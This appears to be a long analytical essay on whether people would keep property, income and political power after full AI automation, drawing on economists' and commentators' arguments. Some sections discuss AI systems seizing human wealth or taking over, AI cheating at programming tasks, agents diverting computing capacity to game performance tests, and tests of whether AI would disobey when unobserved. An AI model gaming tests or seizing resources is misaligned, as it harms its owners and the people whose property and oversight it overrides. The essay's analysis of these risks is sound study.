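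In *On Owning Galaxies*, Lermen (2026) argues that property has always depended on somebody's power to enforce it. He imagines a chief executive who has made a superintelligent AI loyal to himself. The board has the legal right to dismiss him, but he would have little reason to go. An AI loyal to nobody would have even less reason to care about the board's rights. It might not need to break the law to take people's property, since it could persuade them to sign it away.

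Trammell and Patel claim less than their critics suggest. They explore what would follow if Piketty's model fits a future in which capital drives growth, so their conclusions apply only if property rights are still respected. That is a fair defence of the essay, but the critics argue that those rights probably won't be respected.

The essay does suggest one way people could keep some power after machines replace them at work: by remaining able to do a lot of damage. Trammell and Patel were thinking mainly of ordinary people using this threat against the rich. It would probably work less well against AI, which might guard its machines better than any government could and would have good reason to disarm anyone who threatened them.

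### Why AI systems might want secure property

Guive Assadi makes the most detailed case that property would last. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett and colleagues run, so he shares their stake in automation. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution, and Alaska could not defeat them in a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He argues that AI systems that traded with one another would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even if people did no work.

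A small calculation shows when this reason would be strong enough. Suppose people own a share $h$ of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems seize the human share, the loss of trust destroys a fraction $d$ of all wealth. They then have $1-d$ instead of $1-h$, so they gain only if

$$d < h$$

The table assumes that the loss of trust would destroy 10% of all wealth, which is 100 at the start.

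| Share that people own | AI wealth before | AI wealth after a seizure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 90 | +800% |
| 50% | 50 | 90 | +80% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | None |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | −9% |

On these assumptions, people would be safest when they owned very little and in the most danger early on, when machines already did all the work but people still owned nearly everything.

The damage a seizure would do is hard to estimate. Assadi's main evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the country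 needed, whereas AI systems could take everything from people who produced nothing without any factory having to stop.

Filan made much the same objection, arguing that AI systems could distinguish those who do useful work from those who don't, and that everyone doing useful work could feel safe.

Assadi replied that AI systems couldn't be sure of staying on that side. Suppose there are three generations of AI, A, B and C, with C the most capable. The A systems still earn money, but they can see that newer systems will eventually make them obsolete, just as AI did to people. They will want to keep their savings when that happens, so they have a reason to oppose any rule that lets others rob those who are no longer useful. Even if the C systems felt safe, the A systems might go on strike or demand higher pay for the risk.

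Filan pointed out that the C systems could delete the A systems and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Human conquerors can't replace the people they conquer so efficiently. Assadi answered that the A systems could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AI for simple jobs.

This argument seems reasonable if there are many kinds of AI and none of them knows how powerful it will be later. Assadi accepts that it fails if one AI becomes far more powerful than all the others, because that AI would have nobody to reassure. It also fails if AI systems become so good at making agreements that they no longer need property rights to coordinate. Assadi doubts that either will happen. He gives a 5% to 10% chance of a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves its own software, but this is a personal guess based partly on estimates he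 calls extremely noisy.

He also denies that people would lose their rights just because they couldn't follow the more advanced dealings of AI systems. Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, even though he doesn't understand how the company works. But the seller is protected by a state that he and Amazon both need, and Amazon's managers are people.

Our treatment of animals is a reason to doubt that AI systems would obey people and respect their property. Someone who expects AI to surpass people could stop eating pigs to set a good example for it. Assadi argued that most people have never thought about more capable successors, whereas AI systems could not ignore theirs. Filan answered, and Assadi agreed, that people who work on AI risk have thought about them and most still aren't vegetarian.

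### Letting AI systems own property

Assadi wants the law to let AI systems refuse work, earn wages and own anything a person can own once they have lasting goals of their own, so that they have a reason to defend the law. An AI with savings would have something to lose in a revolt. Even an AI that cared only about paper clips might get more of them by earning money and buying them than by starting a war it could lose.

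Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib made a similar proposal earlier, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that current law would leave people and AI in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Both sides then attack, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had from peace.

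Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades and gain from each one. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still want to attack first if it expected an attack, so the rights would help only if both sides believed the peace would last.

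This version of the proposal assumes, as Assadi notes, that AI systems would want to buy human labour, so full automation weakens it. Salib and Goldstein themselves recognise that rights could increase the danger if an AI used its rights to become so powerful that it no longer gained from trading with people or feared fighting them. After full automation, people could still rent out land and machines, but an AI might prefer to take them.

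Assadi's version doesn't need human labour, but it raises the question of why a company would pay to train an AI that could keep its own wages. He answers that companies would train only AI systems that chose to pay the money back, which would give them a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan wasn't convinced, because a company that could make an AI give up its wages could probably make it do anything else, and property rights would then add little protection. Assadi thinks property rights would matter later. The first systems might be easy to align, but their successors' values could drift over many generations, and by then those successors would depend on a legal system that also protected people.

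Zvi thinks the proposal would only change how people lose their wealth. AI systems would be the best investors, so they would end up with nearly all the capital even if they never broke a law. If this took too long, he expects them to work together to take what people had left while still respecting one another's property. Lermen similarly argues that countries often do better by respecting each other's rights than by fighting, but that their treaties don't protect anyone who isn't a party to them.

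It could take decades for AI systems to own so much that they would gain nothing by seizing people's wealth. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while AI wealth grows by 20%. The human share would take about 50 years to fall to 10%, and until then AI systems would end up richer by seizing people's wealth in a conflict that destroyed 10% of all wealth. Letting AI systems own property could therefore create a dangerous period before it made people safer, unless the AI systems had good reasons of their own not to steal.

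Banning AI from owning anything has problems too. Zvi points out that it would be hard for AI systems to do business without property, and Assadi thinks that systems with no rights would have an obvious reason to unite against people. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

### Rich groups without power

Powerful groups have often ruled weaker ones that had something worth taking, and Assadi uses several such cases to argue that rulers rarely take everything. Some of the cases support his argument better than others.

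Britain could have taken the lands of India's royal families, but some of these families kept their estates until 1948. The princes were useful to the British because they governed large areas and mostly stayed loyal. Independent India then promised them yearly payments in return for giving up their states. In 1971, when the princes had little left to offer, India's parliament abolished the payments.

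The Cherokees of the American south-east did much of what the government had asked. They signed treaties and took up the kind of farming Thomas Jefferson had recommended, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government forced them west anyway. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers out. He adds that the decision also hurt the United States, because other tribes no longer trusted its offers and the wars with them got worse.

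Despite that cost, white Americans kept buying and selling land, including land that had belonged to the Cherokees, without much fear that theirs would be taken next. The country took one group's property while keeping its own property rights intact, and Zvi expects AI systems to do the same.

Lermen gives the example of the Aztecs, who were very rich but lost their gold to the Spanish because they were militarily weaker. Assadi replies that the conquistadors didn't take everything. He thinks expropriation is most extreme when two societies with no shared legal system suddenly meet and one is much more powerful, and he expects AI to join the human economy gradually instead.

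Gradual contact under shared laws probably helps, but it didn't save the Cherokees. It seems to have mattered more whether the stronger side still needed the weaker one, and whether its own members thought they might be treated the same way. After full automation, AI systems would no longer need people. In the argument about obsolete AI systems, Assadi tries to show that AI systems could still think they might be treated the same way as people.

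### Whether AI systems follow their rules today

None of this would matter much if AI did as it was told. A reader who replied to Lermen suggested that a future AI might follow its company's written rules as the company intended. Those rules tell it to serve users and obey the law, and a rapid transition to superintelligence may leave no time to replace them or to abolish money. Another reader objected that AI systems which cheat at programming tasks clearly haven't absorbed the rules. A third answered that models mostly follow the rules, but learn to cheat at programming because training rewards it. The third reader also mentioned results showing that cheating can spread into other kinds of misbehaviour, and that changing the prompts used in training makes models cheat less.

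Cheating of this kind mainly hurts the AI's owner, who pays for work the AI hasn't really done. AI agents can also harm other firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Such cases are more relevant to whether AI would respect property, because the victim doesn't own the AI and can't correct it.

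Even an AI that followed its rules perfectly might not protect property. A commenter on Lermen's essay pointed out that OpenAI had a rule against its models acting as enforcers of the law. An AI could obey that rule and do nothing when it saw someone being robbed.

Today's AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they have little to gain from disobeying on a large scale. Their cheating at programming tasks shows that developers can't yet rely on them to obey, even when the stakes for the AI are low. We can't infer from this cheating how often a more capable system would disobey if it had much more to gain.

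### Whether competition would reward obedient AI

Companies don't want to pay for AI that cheats them, so competition might favour well-behaved systems. Pinter studies this with a model in which each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent can use it for productive work or divert it to something the owner never authorised, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score, and the owner can't directly control how the agent divides the capacity.

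The agent diverts capacity until the last unit is worth the same to it either way:

$$m \times \Pi_a = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}$$

On the left, $\Pi_a$ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and $m$ is the fraction of profits that the firm can expect to keep after a possible disaster. The right side is the gain in the agent's score from diverting one more unit. This gain shrinks as the amount diverted, $b$, grows, and $\psi$ and $b_0$ set how tempting diversion is.

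If agents across the economy divert more capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms then want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful work brings in more profit. This gives the agents a reason to return to useful work. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy part of every firm's income without affecting the agents' scores, which makes useful work less attractive.

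Suppose an agent always gains 8 from diverting a unit of capacity. When diversion is rare, a unit of useful work earns 10 and the firm can expect to keep 95% of that, so useful work is worth 9.5 and the agents choose it over diversion. When diversion is common, useful work is scarcer and earns 11, but the firm can expect to keep only 70% of that. Useful work is then worth 7.7, so the agents keep diverting. The same economy could get stuck in either state.

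In the simplest version of the model, wages are the only prices that adjust, and they would matter very little to firms after full automation. In a version with two industries, the prices of goods play a similar role, so prices might still impose some discipline, but only if the AI cared about profit.

Pinter also finds that firms can invest too much in AI, because each one ignores how much its own agents add to the risk they all share. Checking the agents more closely doesn't always help. If every firm does it, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Moving some money from extra AI capacity into checks can work better.

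Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible numbers to use in the model. Their central answers imply that AI agents currently divert little capacity and that the risk of a common disaster hardly changes this. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and an obvious weakness is that it relies on AI systems to estimate how badly AI behaves.

Even perfect market discipline would protect only the people whom firms have a reason to please. Competition could therefore reward AI systems for obeying their owners without rewarding them for respecting everyone's property. For example, a firm might buy an AI that never cheated its owner but was very good at taking land from people who weren't customers.

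### What would settle the question

Lower cheating rates in ordinary tests would be only weak evidence that AI that no longer needed people would still obey them. Tests that gave an AI a convincing chance to gain money or power by disobeying, and led it to believe that nobody could stop it, would provide better evidence. If successive generations kept refusing such chances as they became more capable, and researchers could confirm from the models' inner workings that they hadn't recognised the test, it would be much more reasonable to expect obedience.

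Assadi's argument needs a different test. Researchers could let many AI agents of different abilities trade for a long time in a simulated economy, then make the weakest agents useless and see whether the others let them keep their savings. The result would be more informative if the agents knew that better models would later replace them too. If the stronger agents regularly robbed the useless ones and went on trading peacefully among themselves, we would lose the best reason to expect human property to last. If they left the useless ones alone, that would support Assadi, though agents in a simulation might be more generous than AI systems that could gain a whole planet.

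## Whether people without wages could afford to live

Even if the law still protected people's property and markets still worked, people whose wages had collapsed could live on other income only if it kept up with the price of food, shelter and energy.

### How far wages could fall

Barnett's argument that scarce land could push wages below subsistence rests on a simple model, in which output is

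$$Y = A L^a K^b N^c \quad \text{with } a + b + c = 1$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of workers, human or machine, $K$ is other capital such as factories, and $N$ is land. The model has constant returns to scale, but nobody can add land, so if workers and factories both become $n$ times as numerous, wages are multiplied by $n^{-c}$.

The number $c$ is also the share of income that goes to landowners. If that share is 5%, a thousandfold increase in workers and factories reduces wages by only 29%, a loss that better technology could easily offset. If it is 30%, the same increase reduces wages by 87%.

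Even in the milder case, wages fall to 71% of their old level and the rent on an acre rises about 700-fold, so a day's wage rents about a thousandth as much land as before. Whether people can live on that wage depends on how much land it takes to feed and house them.

Barnett expects technology to stop making up the difference eventually. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10<sup>129</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2125 at about two in three, twice his estimate for 2045. The 30,000-year calculation shows only that growth must end some day, so it does little to support a date as early as 2125.

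### Why prices decide the matter

Manufactured goods would probably become very cheap, since machines could make them without human help. Land is different, because machines need it too. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm on a plot that size might produce 10 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run around ten of today's AI chips. The plot's owner could rent it to a farmer or a data centre operator, whichever paid more.

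If the economy grows 1,000-fold while people's share of all income falls from nearly 100% to 1%, their total income rises tenfold. They can then buy ten times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but if land prices rise 1,000-fold, they can afford only a hundredth as much land as before.

A 1,000-fold rise may sound extreme, but it is roughly what would happen if landowners simply kept their present share of income. The economy would be 1,000 times as large and there would be no more land. If people spent everything they had on natural resources, the fraction of the world's resources they could rent would be

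$$\frac{h}{s}$$

where $h$ is people's share of all income and $s$ is the share that goes to the owners of natural resources. The size of the economy doesn't appear in the formula at all. The table assumes that $s$ starts at 5%, the economy grows 1,000-fold and people end up with 1% of income.

| Natural resources' share of income | Rise in their price | Fraction people could rent |
|---|---|---|
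| 1% | 200-fold | All |
| 5% | 1,000-fold | 20% |
| 25% | 5,000-fold | 4% |
| 100% | 20,000-fold | 1% |

If human income could rent a fifth of the world's resources, that would probably be enough to feed everyone as long as incomes were roughly equal, since crops now cover about an eighth of the world's land. But if the poorer half of humanity received only 1% of human income, they could rent just 0.2% of the world's resources.

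Food might also need much less land, because machines could grow it in stacked greenhouses or make some of it from electricity. Electricity could get cheaper as long as there was room for more solar panels. Korinek and Juelfs note that falling wages make labour redundant only if they fall faster than the cost of subsistence. They think wages would probably fall faster if machines increasingly outperformed people at turning energy and raw materials into output.

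### When natural resources would become scarce

Trammell and Patel say that natural resources' share of income is now about 5%, much lower than in the distant past, and shows few signs of recovering. They cite Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024) on this point. They expect the share to approach 100% if technology nears its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it could stay low for a long time before that.

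*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that technological progress has greatly increased the returns to land in recent decades. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, says that for most of history land was scarce and people were disposable, that the Industrial Revolution reversed this, and that AI could reverse it again.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Returns to land can rise a lot without changing land's share of income, as long as the rest of the economy grows equally fast. The 5% figure also leaves out most of the value of urban land, which comes from being near other people. Trammell and Patel say including that value would make the share much higher.

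If the resource share stayed flat, owners of capital rather than landowners would get most of the gains from growth, but the price of land would still rise as fast as the economy grew. For people living on a fixed income, farmland rent is therefore a better warning sign than the resource share.

### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that people's role in production would shrink, as the role of horses had when farmers bought tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, cars and lorries had spread. Farmers had used roughly a quarter of the country's cropland to feed these animals, and put much of it to other uses as their numbers fell.

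The country now has more than 6 million horses, although this figure isn't quite comparable because it includes many that don't live on farms. People keep most of them for riding, racing and company. On Patel's podcast, Imas said that people would avoid being replaced at work, as horses were, only if customers valued having a human provide the service. But even horses kept for company depend on their owners' money.

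Farmers also decided how many foals their horses had. A horse rarely lives beyond 30, so numbers would have collapsed by 1960 even if farmers had only stopped breeding horses and never slaughtered any. People whose work lost its value could still have as many children as before, provided they could feed them.

The most important difference between horses and people is that horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. A horse that owned its pasture could have kept grazing however cheap tractors became, and one that owned shares in Ford could have gained from tractor sales. The fall in the number of horses shows what can happen to workers who have no income except their keep. It doesn't show whether people would keep their property and votes once nobody needed their work, which is what the optimists and pessimists disagree about. Many people own almost nothing, so the vote may be their only advantage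 over horses.

### An economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which copied human minds, or "ems", do the work, and ordinary people lose their wages but mostly keep their property. Anyone who needs another good engineer can copy one for the price of the hardware, so competition pushes an em's wage down to about the cost of keeping it running. Ordinary people can't live on such wages and have to retire.

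Hanson expects people as a group to do very well at first, because they start out owning nearly everything and the em economy might double every month or so. Their share of wealth would shrink, but from a very high level. The ems would crowd into a few cities, and people would live elsewhere, where land would presumably be cheaper. But people without investments, insurance or anyone to support them could starve.

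At that speed, whether people could live off their savings would depend on prices. If your savings double every month and prices stay the same, you can live indefinitely on savings equal to one month's expenses by spending the gain and keeping the rest. But if food and rent also double in price every month, those savings last only a month. Hanson thinks the era might be over within a year or two, so people would have little time to buy shares after it had begun.

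### Who would buy the goods

Korinek and Juelfs reject as a fallacy the common argument that such an economy couldn't work because firms need customers and customers need wages. Somebody has to buy what firms produce, but people can pay with dividends, rent or benefits, and governments can buy things too. The buyers needn't even be people. An economy could put all its output into more machines, with server farms replacing farms that grow food. Markets could then thrive while most people couldn't afford to take part in them.

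In February 2026 the opposite fear briefly unsettled investors on Wall Street. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional memo from June 2028, presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2% and American shares have fallen 38% from their peak. Firms that lose customers cut costs by buying more AI, which puts more people out of work. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

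The market-making firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data (Fortune, 2026), but data from early 2026 can't rule out a crisis in 2028. Krugman objected more generally, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, that although workers and firms that lose out would spend less, higher productivity would lower prices and leave everyone else with more to spend. He thought AI could cause a recession only if the losers were deep in debt and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he saw no evidence of that.

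In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked out what would have to happen for demand to collapse. In the paper's example, 100 workers on an island catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Machines then take over both jobs. They could produce 10,000 items a day, but the workers have no money and the owners want only 200 items in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

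In a numerical version, where workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20, output falls by nearly half when labour's share of income drops from 60% to 5%. But the calculation assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. When Imas added investment, he found that it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent the slump. He considers that unrealistic unless there were many more profitable things to invest in, although AI might well provide them. Patel found it crazy to imagine that nobody would want to build another data centre in a world with such powerful AI. Imas agrees that a fall in output is unlikely, but thinks weak demand could slow growth.

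He also describes a slower decline, from a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. Young people save out of their wages, so when automation reduces wages, there is less money for new capital. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% but eventually falls to 4.2% below where it started. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) makes the strongest case for taking a slump seriously. Each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the customers that other firms lose as a result. If the central bank does nothing, output can fall even though productivity has risen. If it cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom. The cuts could raise inflation at first, and the bank might later be unable to cut rates any further. The paper doesn't predict a slump, and its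 remedy of keeping people in work would matter less once no firm needed workers.

A slump would be painful, but avoiding one wouldn't feed people who had no income. If the island's owners decided to build spaceships, all the machines would be in use and output would soar, but the 100 workers would still have nothing to eat.

### When a small share of wealth would be enough

Trammell's claim that modest savings might pay for a lot depends on prices as well as returns, and he expects most machine-made goods to get cheaper fast. The savings a person needs to live on forever are

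$$\frac{c}{r - \pi}$$

where $c$ is the first year's living costs, $r$ is the yearly return on savings and $\pi$ is how fast living costs rise. The table assumes costs of $10,000 and a return of 25%.

| Yearly change in living costs | Savings needed |
|---|---|
| −10% | $29,000 |
| 0% | $40,000 |
| +15% | $100,000 |
| +24% | $1,000,000 |
| +25% or more | No amount is enough |

Trammell is right if living costs stay roughly flat, but rising land costs could overturn that conclusion even if land is a small part of the budget. Suppose $500 of the $10,000 goes on land, and that cost rises by 25% a year while other prices stay flat. Someone with $50,000, which looks like more than enough, would run out of money after about 30 years.

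Owning certain assets would help people without wages. A family that could feed itself from its own farm would not be hurt by rising land prices, and if it rented out a spare field, it would get richer as demand from machines raised the rent. Unlike a fixed sum in dollars, a pension that rose with the cost of food and housing would also be safe for as long as somebody paid it.

People would also need protection from harms other than theft. A commenter on *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* says people could do very well if some of them own capital, nobody takes it from them, and they can pass and enforce laws against things like new kinds of lethal pollution or a swarm of solar collectors that blocks out the sun. Without sunlight, a farm would be worth little even if its owner kept it.

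## Whether governments would share wealth with people they no longer need

People with no wages and almost no property would have to live on what their government gave them. Supporting them might take only a small share of a much larger economy, so governments could probably afford it. It's less certain that they would keep paying people who no longer worked, served as soldiers or paid much tax.

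### A century of welfare spending

Barnett and colleagues think governments would share wealth with people they no longer need, and their main evidence is the growth of the welfare state. Social spending in today's rich countries has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% now. Nearly every country has increased social spending as it got richer, and much of the money goes to old and disabled people, who can't put much pressure on governments by going on strike.

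But workers also gained votes, unions and better pay during the same century. We can't tell from the record what governments would have done if most people had stopped being useful to them.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that the trend has any deep cause that would make it continue. But in *AI & Jobs* he also gives the optimists a good point. Welfare spending kept rising even as armies became smaller and more technical, which should have made ordinary people less of a threat. Against this, he points to the recent American cuts to foreign aid. The aid cost little and reportedly did a lot of good, but its recipients couldn't vote in American elections or strike against American firms. Still, the United States had funded its aid agency for more than 60 years before the cuts.

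### What oil has done to governments

Oil states are a useful precedent because their governments can raise a lot of money without many workers. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments survive and increases some kinds of corruption. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become a democracy. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy. Other minerals and farm products aren't as consistently linked to these effects.

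In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo object that earlier studies covered short periods and compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. They collected data going back to 1800 and found no sign of a resource curse when they compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent, such as geography.

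*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often. If only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person a year are counted as oil states, the others became democratic five times as often.

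Oil income seems to have helped keep dictatorships in power only since the 1970s. One explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over the oil industry that decade. This is a problem for proposals to tax AI companies to support the public, because the tax would give governments the same kind of income.

Causation could also run the other way. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a summary from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte's argument that conflict and bad institutions make countries depend on resources by causing other industries to fail. Ross replies that bad government also scares off oil companies, which should reduce oil production in badly run countries, so the true effect of oil may be larger than it looks.

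The evidence for a resource curse is much weaker in countries that were already democratic. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms weaker ones. The resource curse is therefore a good reason to expect dictatorships to last longer under full automation, but it gives little reason to expect that a democracy like Denmark would become a dictatorship.

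### Why some oil states share

| Place | Was it democratic before the oil money? | What people get | Why the government shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | A generous welfare state and a public fund worth roughly $2 trillion | Voters can remove it, and it needs their taxes |
| Alaska | Yes, as part of the United States | A yearly dividend for almost every resident | Voters can remove it |
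| Qatar | No | Secure jobs, early retirement and large pensions for citizens | It has few citizens and wants them to be loyal |
| Angola | No | Very little for most people | It has little reason to |

In 2023, Qatar exported well over $100,000 worth of oil and gas for each of its citizens. Angola exported about $1,000 worth per person, so even an honest government couldn't have made everyone rich. But Angola's government could have done much better. About a third of Angolans live in extreme poverty, while a former president's daughter became a billionaire. One party has governed since independence in 1975, and it fought a civil war for the first 27 years.

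Norway is the most encouraging case, but it doesn't show what would happen if a state stopped needing its people. Its fund pays for about a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxes, many of them on people's work.

When oil revenue fell in 2016, Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend roughly in half. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore it, but the legislature has usually kept it below what the old formula would pay. If voters in a democracy can lose half of a very popular payment, a payment to people without any power would be even easier to cut.

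### Who the Qataris would be

Barnett and colleagues' comparison with Qatar is attractive because Qatari citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month, while migrants make up about 94% of the workforce.

The comparison with Qatar is reassuring only if people keep the kind of control that makes Qatari citizens secure. The emir commands the army, Qataris run the government, and the state can send any migrant home. AI systems that ran the army and the police would resemble the Mamluks more than Qatar's migrant builders. The Mamluks were enslaved soldiers whom Egypt's rulers bought to fight for them, and they seized the country in 1250.

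Even if the AI obeyed, most people might have little influence over those who controlled it. Ordinary Qataris can't vote the emir out, and in 2024 the country abolished elections to its advisory council after holding them only once. They have remained rich anyway, which supports the optimists. But the emir still needs loyal citizens to staff the government and army, especially since foreigners greatly outnumber them, and full automation would remove that need.

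Even if a government shared its wealth with its citizens, as Qatar does with its gas revenue, people in other countries might get none of it. A family in Nepal with a son working in Qatar gets money from Qatar only through his wages, because it has no claim on the gas. If a machine replaced him, the family would get nothing.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that 19th-century elites gave poor men the vote mainly because they feared revolt, even though the new voters would then vote to tax them. Elites could have kept power and given the poor some money whenever revolt seemed close, but the poor knew that the payments would stop once the danger had passed.

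Suppose a revolution would get workers 5 a year, after the damage it caused, and the rich could afford to pay them 10 a year to prevent it. The rich would pay only in years when workers could revolt. If workers can revolt now but in only one later year out of ten, they would get about 29 over 20 years from payments and 100 from a revolution, so they would revolt. Giving them the vote could prevent this, because they could then tax the rich every year and get 200.

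If workers could threaten a revolution in nine out of ten later years, the payments would come to about 181, and the rich wouldn't need to give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, with its strong socialist party, built a welfare state first. If machines made revolution impossible, the rich in the model would give workers neither money nor the vote.

Britain fits the theory reasonably well. It extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, partly because of the First World War. Income inequality in England and Wales, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901.

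Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They could not directly measure how frightened a government was, so they counted revolutionary events in other countries, which would have alarmed elites and encouraged rebels at home. One extra event raised the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries by about two percentage points and the odds of a major voting reform by 75%. Unmeasured differences between countries could explain the result, but only if they mattered at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones.

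But fear wasn't the only reason. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed, especially to votes for women. So a group can gain power without first threatening a revolution.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel applied this theory to AI in 2021. As Trammell and Patel summarise his argument, industrialisation gave workers economic power, which led to political power, so people will lose their political power if AI takes away their economic power. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) similarly argues that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last.

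Elites who have given people the vote may later want to take it away. The 2000 model assumes that they never do, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) drops this assumption. In its model, democracy gives the rich a reason to stage a coup because it taxes them more, and democracy is less likely to last in very unequal societies. Full automation could increase inequality and make soldiers unnecessary, so a coup might become more attractive to the rich and easier to carry out.

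### Keeping power without work

Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to do damage could replace work as a source of power. AI might give many more people that ability, for example by helping them design a virus. Demanding $100,000 a year for not releasing one would be illegal, but they see the ban as a political choice. They think a society could deliberately give everyone enough power to be heard, and compare this to going to the gym after physical work disappears.

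If everyone could release a deadly virus and one person in a million did, there would be about 8,000 attacks. A commenter on the essay who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that viruses don't harm data centres, so a state that ran on machines would have less to fear from them. But it would have a strong reason to control or reduce a population that could make such viruses.

Machines could also remove an older limit on rulers, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days. A robot army would need a substitute for that check. A law could require several independent institutions to approve any use of robots against citizens, but it would work only if the robots' software enforced it and no ruler could secretly change the software. The political scientist Boix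 expects AI to strengthen state surveillance, so governments might rarely need to use robots against citizens.

Leicht doesn't think other kinds of leverage would replace work. People who lived on benefits couldn't threaten to stop spending, because the government could keep the money and spend it itself. Giving everyone a share of the world's computing power wouldn't help much either if those who controlled the army could take it back.

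He still expects welfare and democracy to survive for some time, out of habit and shared values, but he worries that support for welfare might eventually fade. People support it partly because they can imagine needing it, and a small group of owners with nothing in common with everyone else might lose that sympathy. The owners could then cut welfare a little each year, and other people would have no means of reversing the cuts.

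Leicht therefore wants automation to go no faster than institutions can adapt. Governments could encourage firms to use people where AI is still weak, support tools that make workers more productive, and require human involvement where it improves the result. Meanwhile, they would build a support system that lasts, reaches other countries and lets most people contribute something valuable. He says nobody is close to having such a plan. Full automation would also make it very hard for most people to contribute something valuable, so his proposals would do more to gain time than to give people lasting leverage.

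### Ways of sharing the wealth

Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts. High taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard, because nobody would need to, and people tend to find inherited wealth less fair than high wages.

The best policy depends on which incomes grow. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a review from September 2026, Growiec, Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka argue that nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital. They expect this capital to be scarce, while AI software becomes abundant because firms can copy it easily.

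| Policy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax capital and pay everyone a basic income | It reaches nearly all income | Owners can move capital abroad or lobby for lower payments |
| Give everyone an equal share of capital | Payments grow with the economy | People could lose their shares if the law let them sell |
| Sell permits to build chips and robots | Companies pay before they build, so evasion is harder | It needs close monitoring and agreement between countries |
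| Tax land and natural resources | Nobody can move land abroad | It can't raise more than these resources earn |
| Tax consumption | A steady rate doesn't discourage saving | It misses income that owners or AI systems keep reinvesting |
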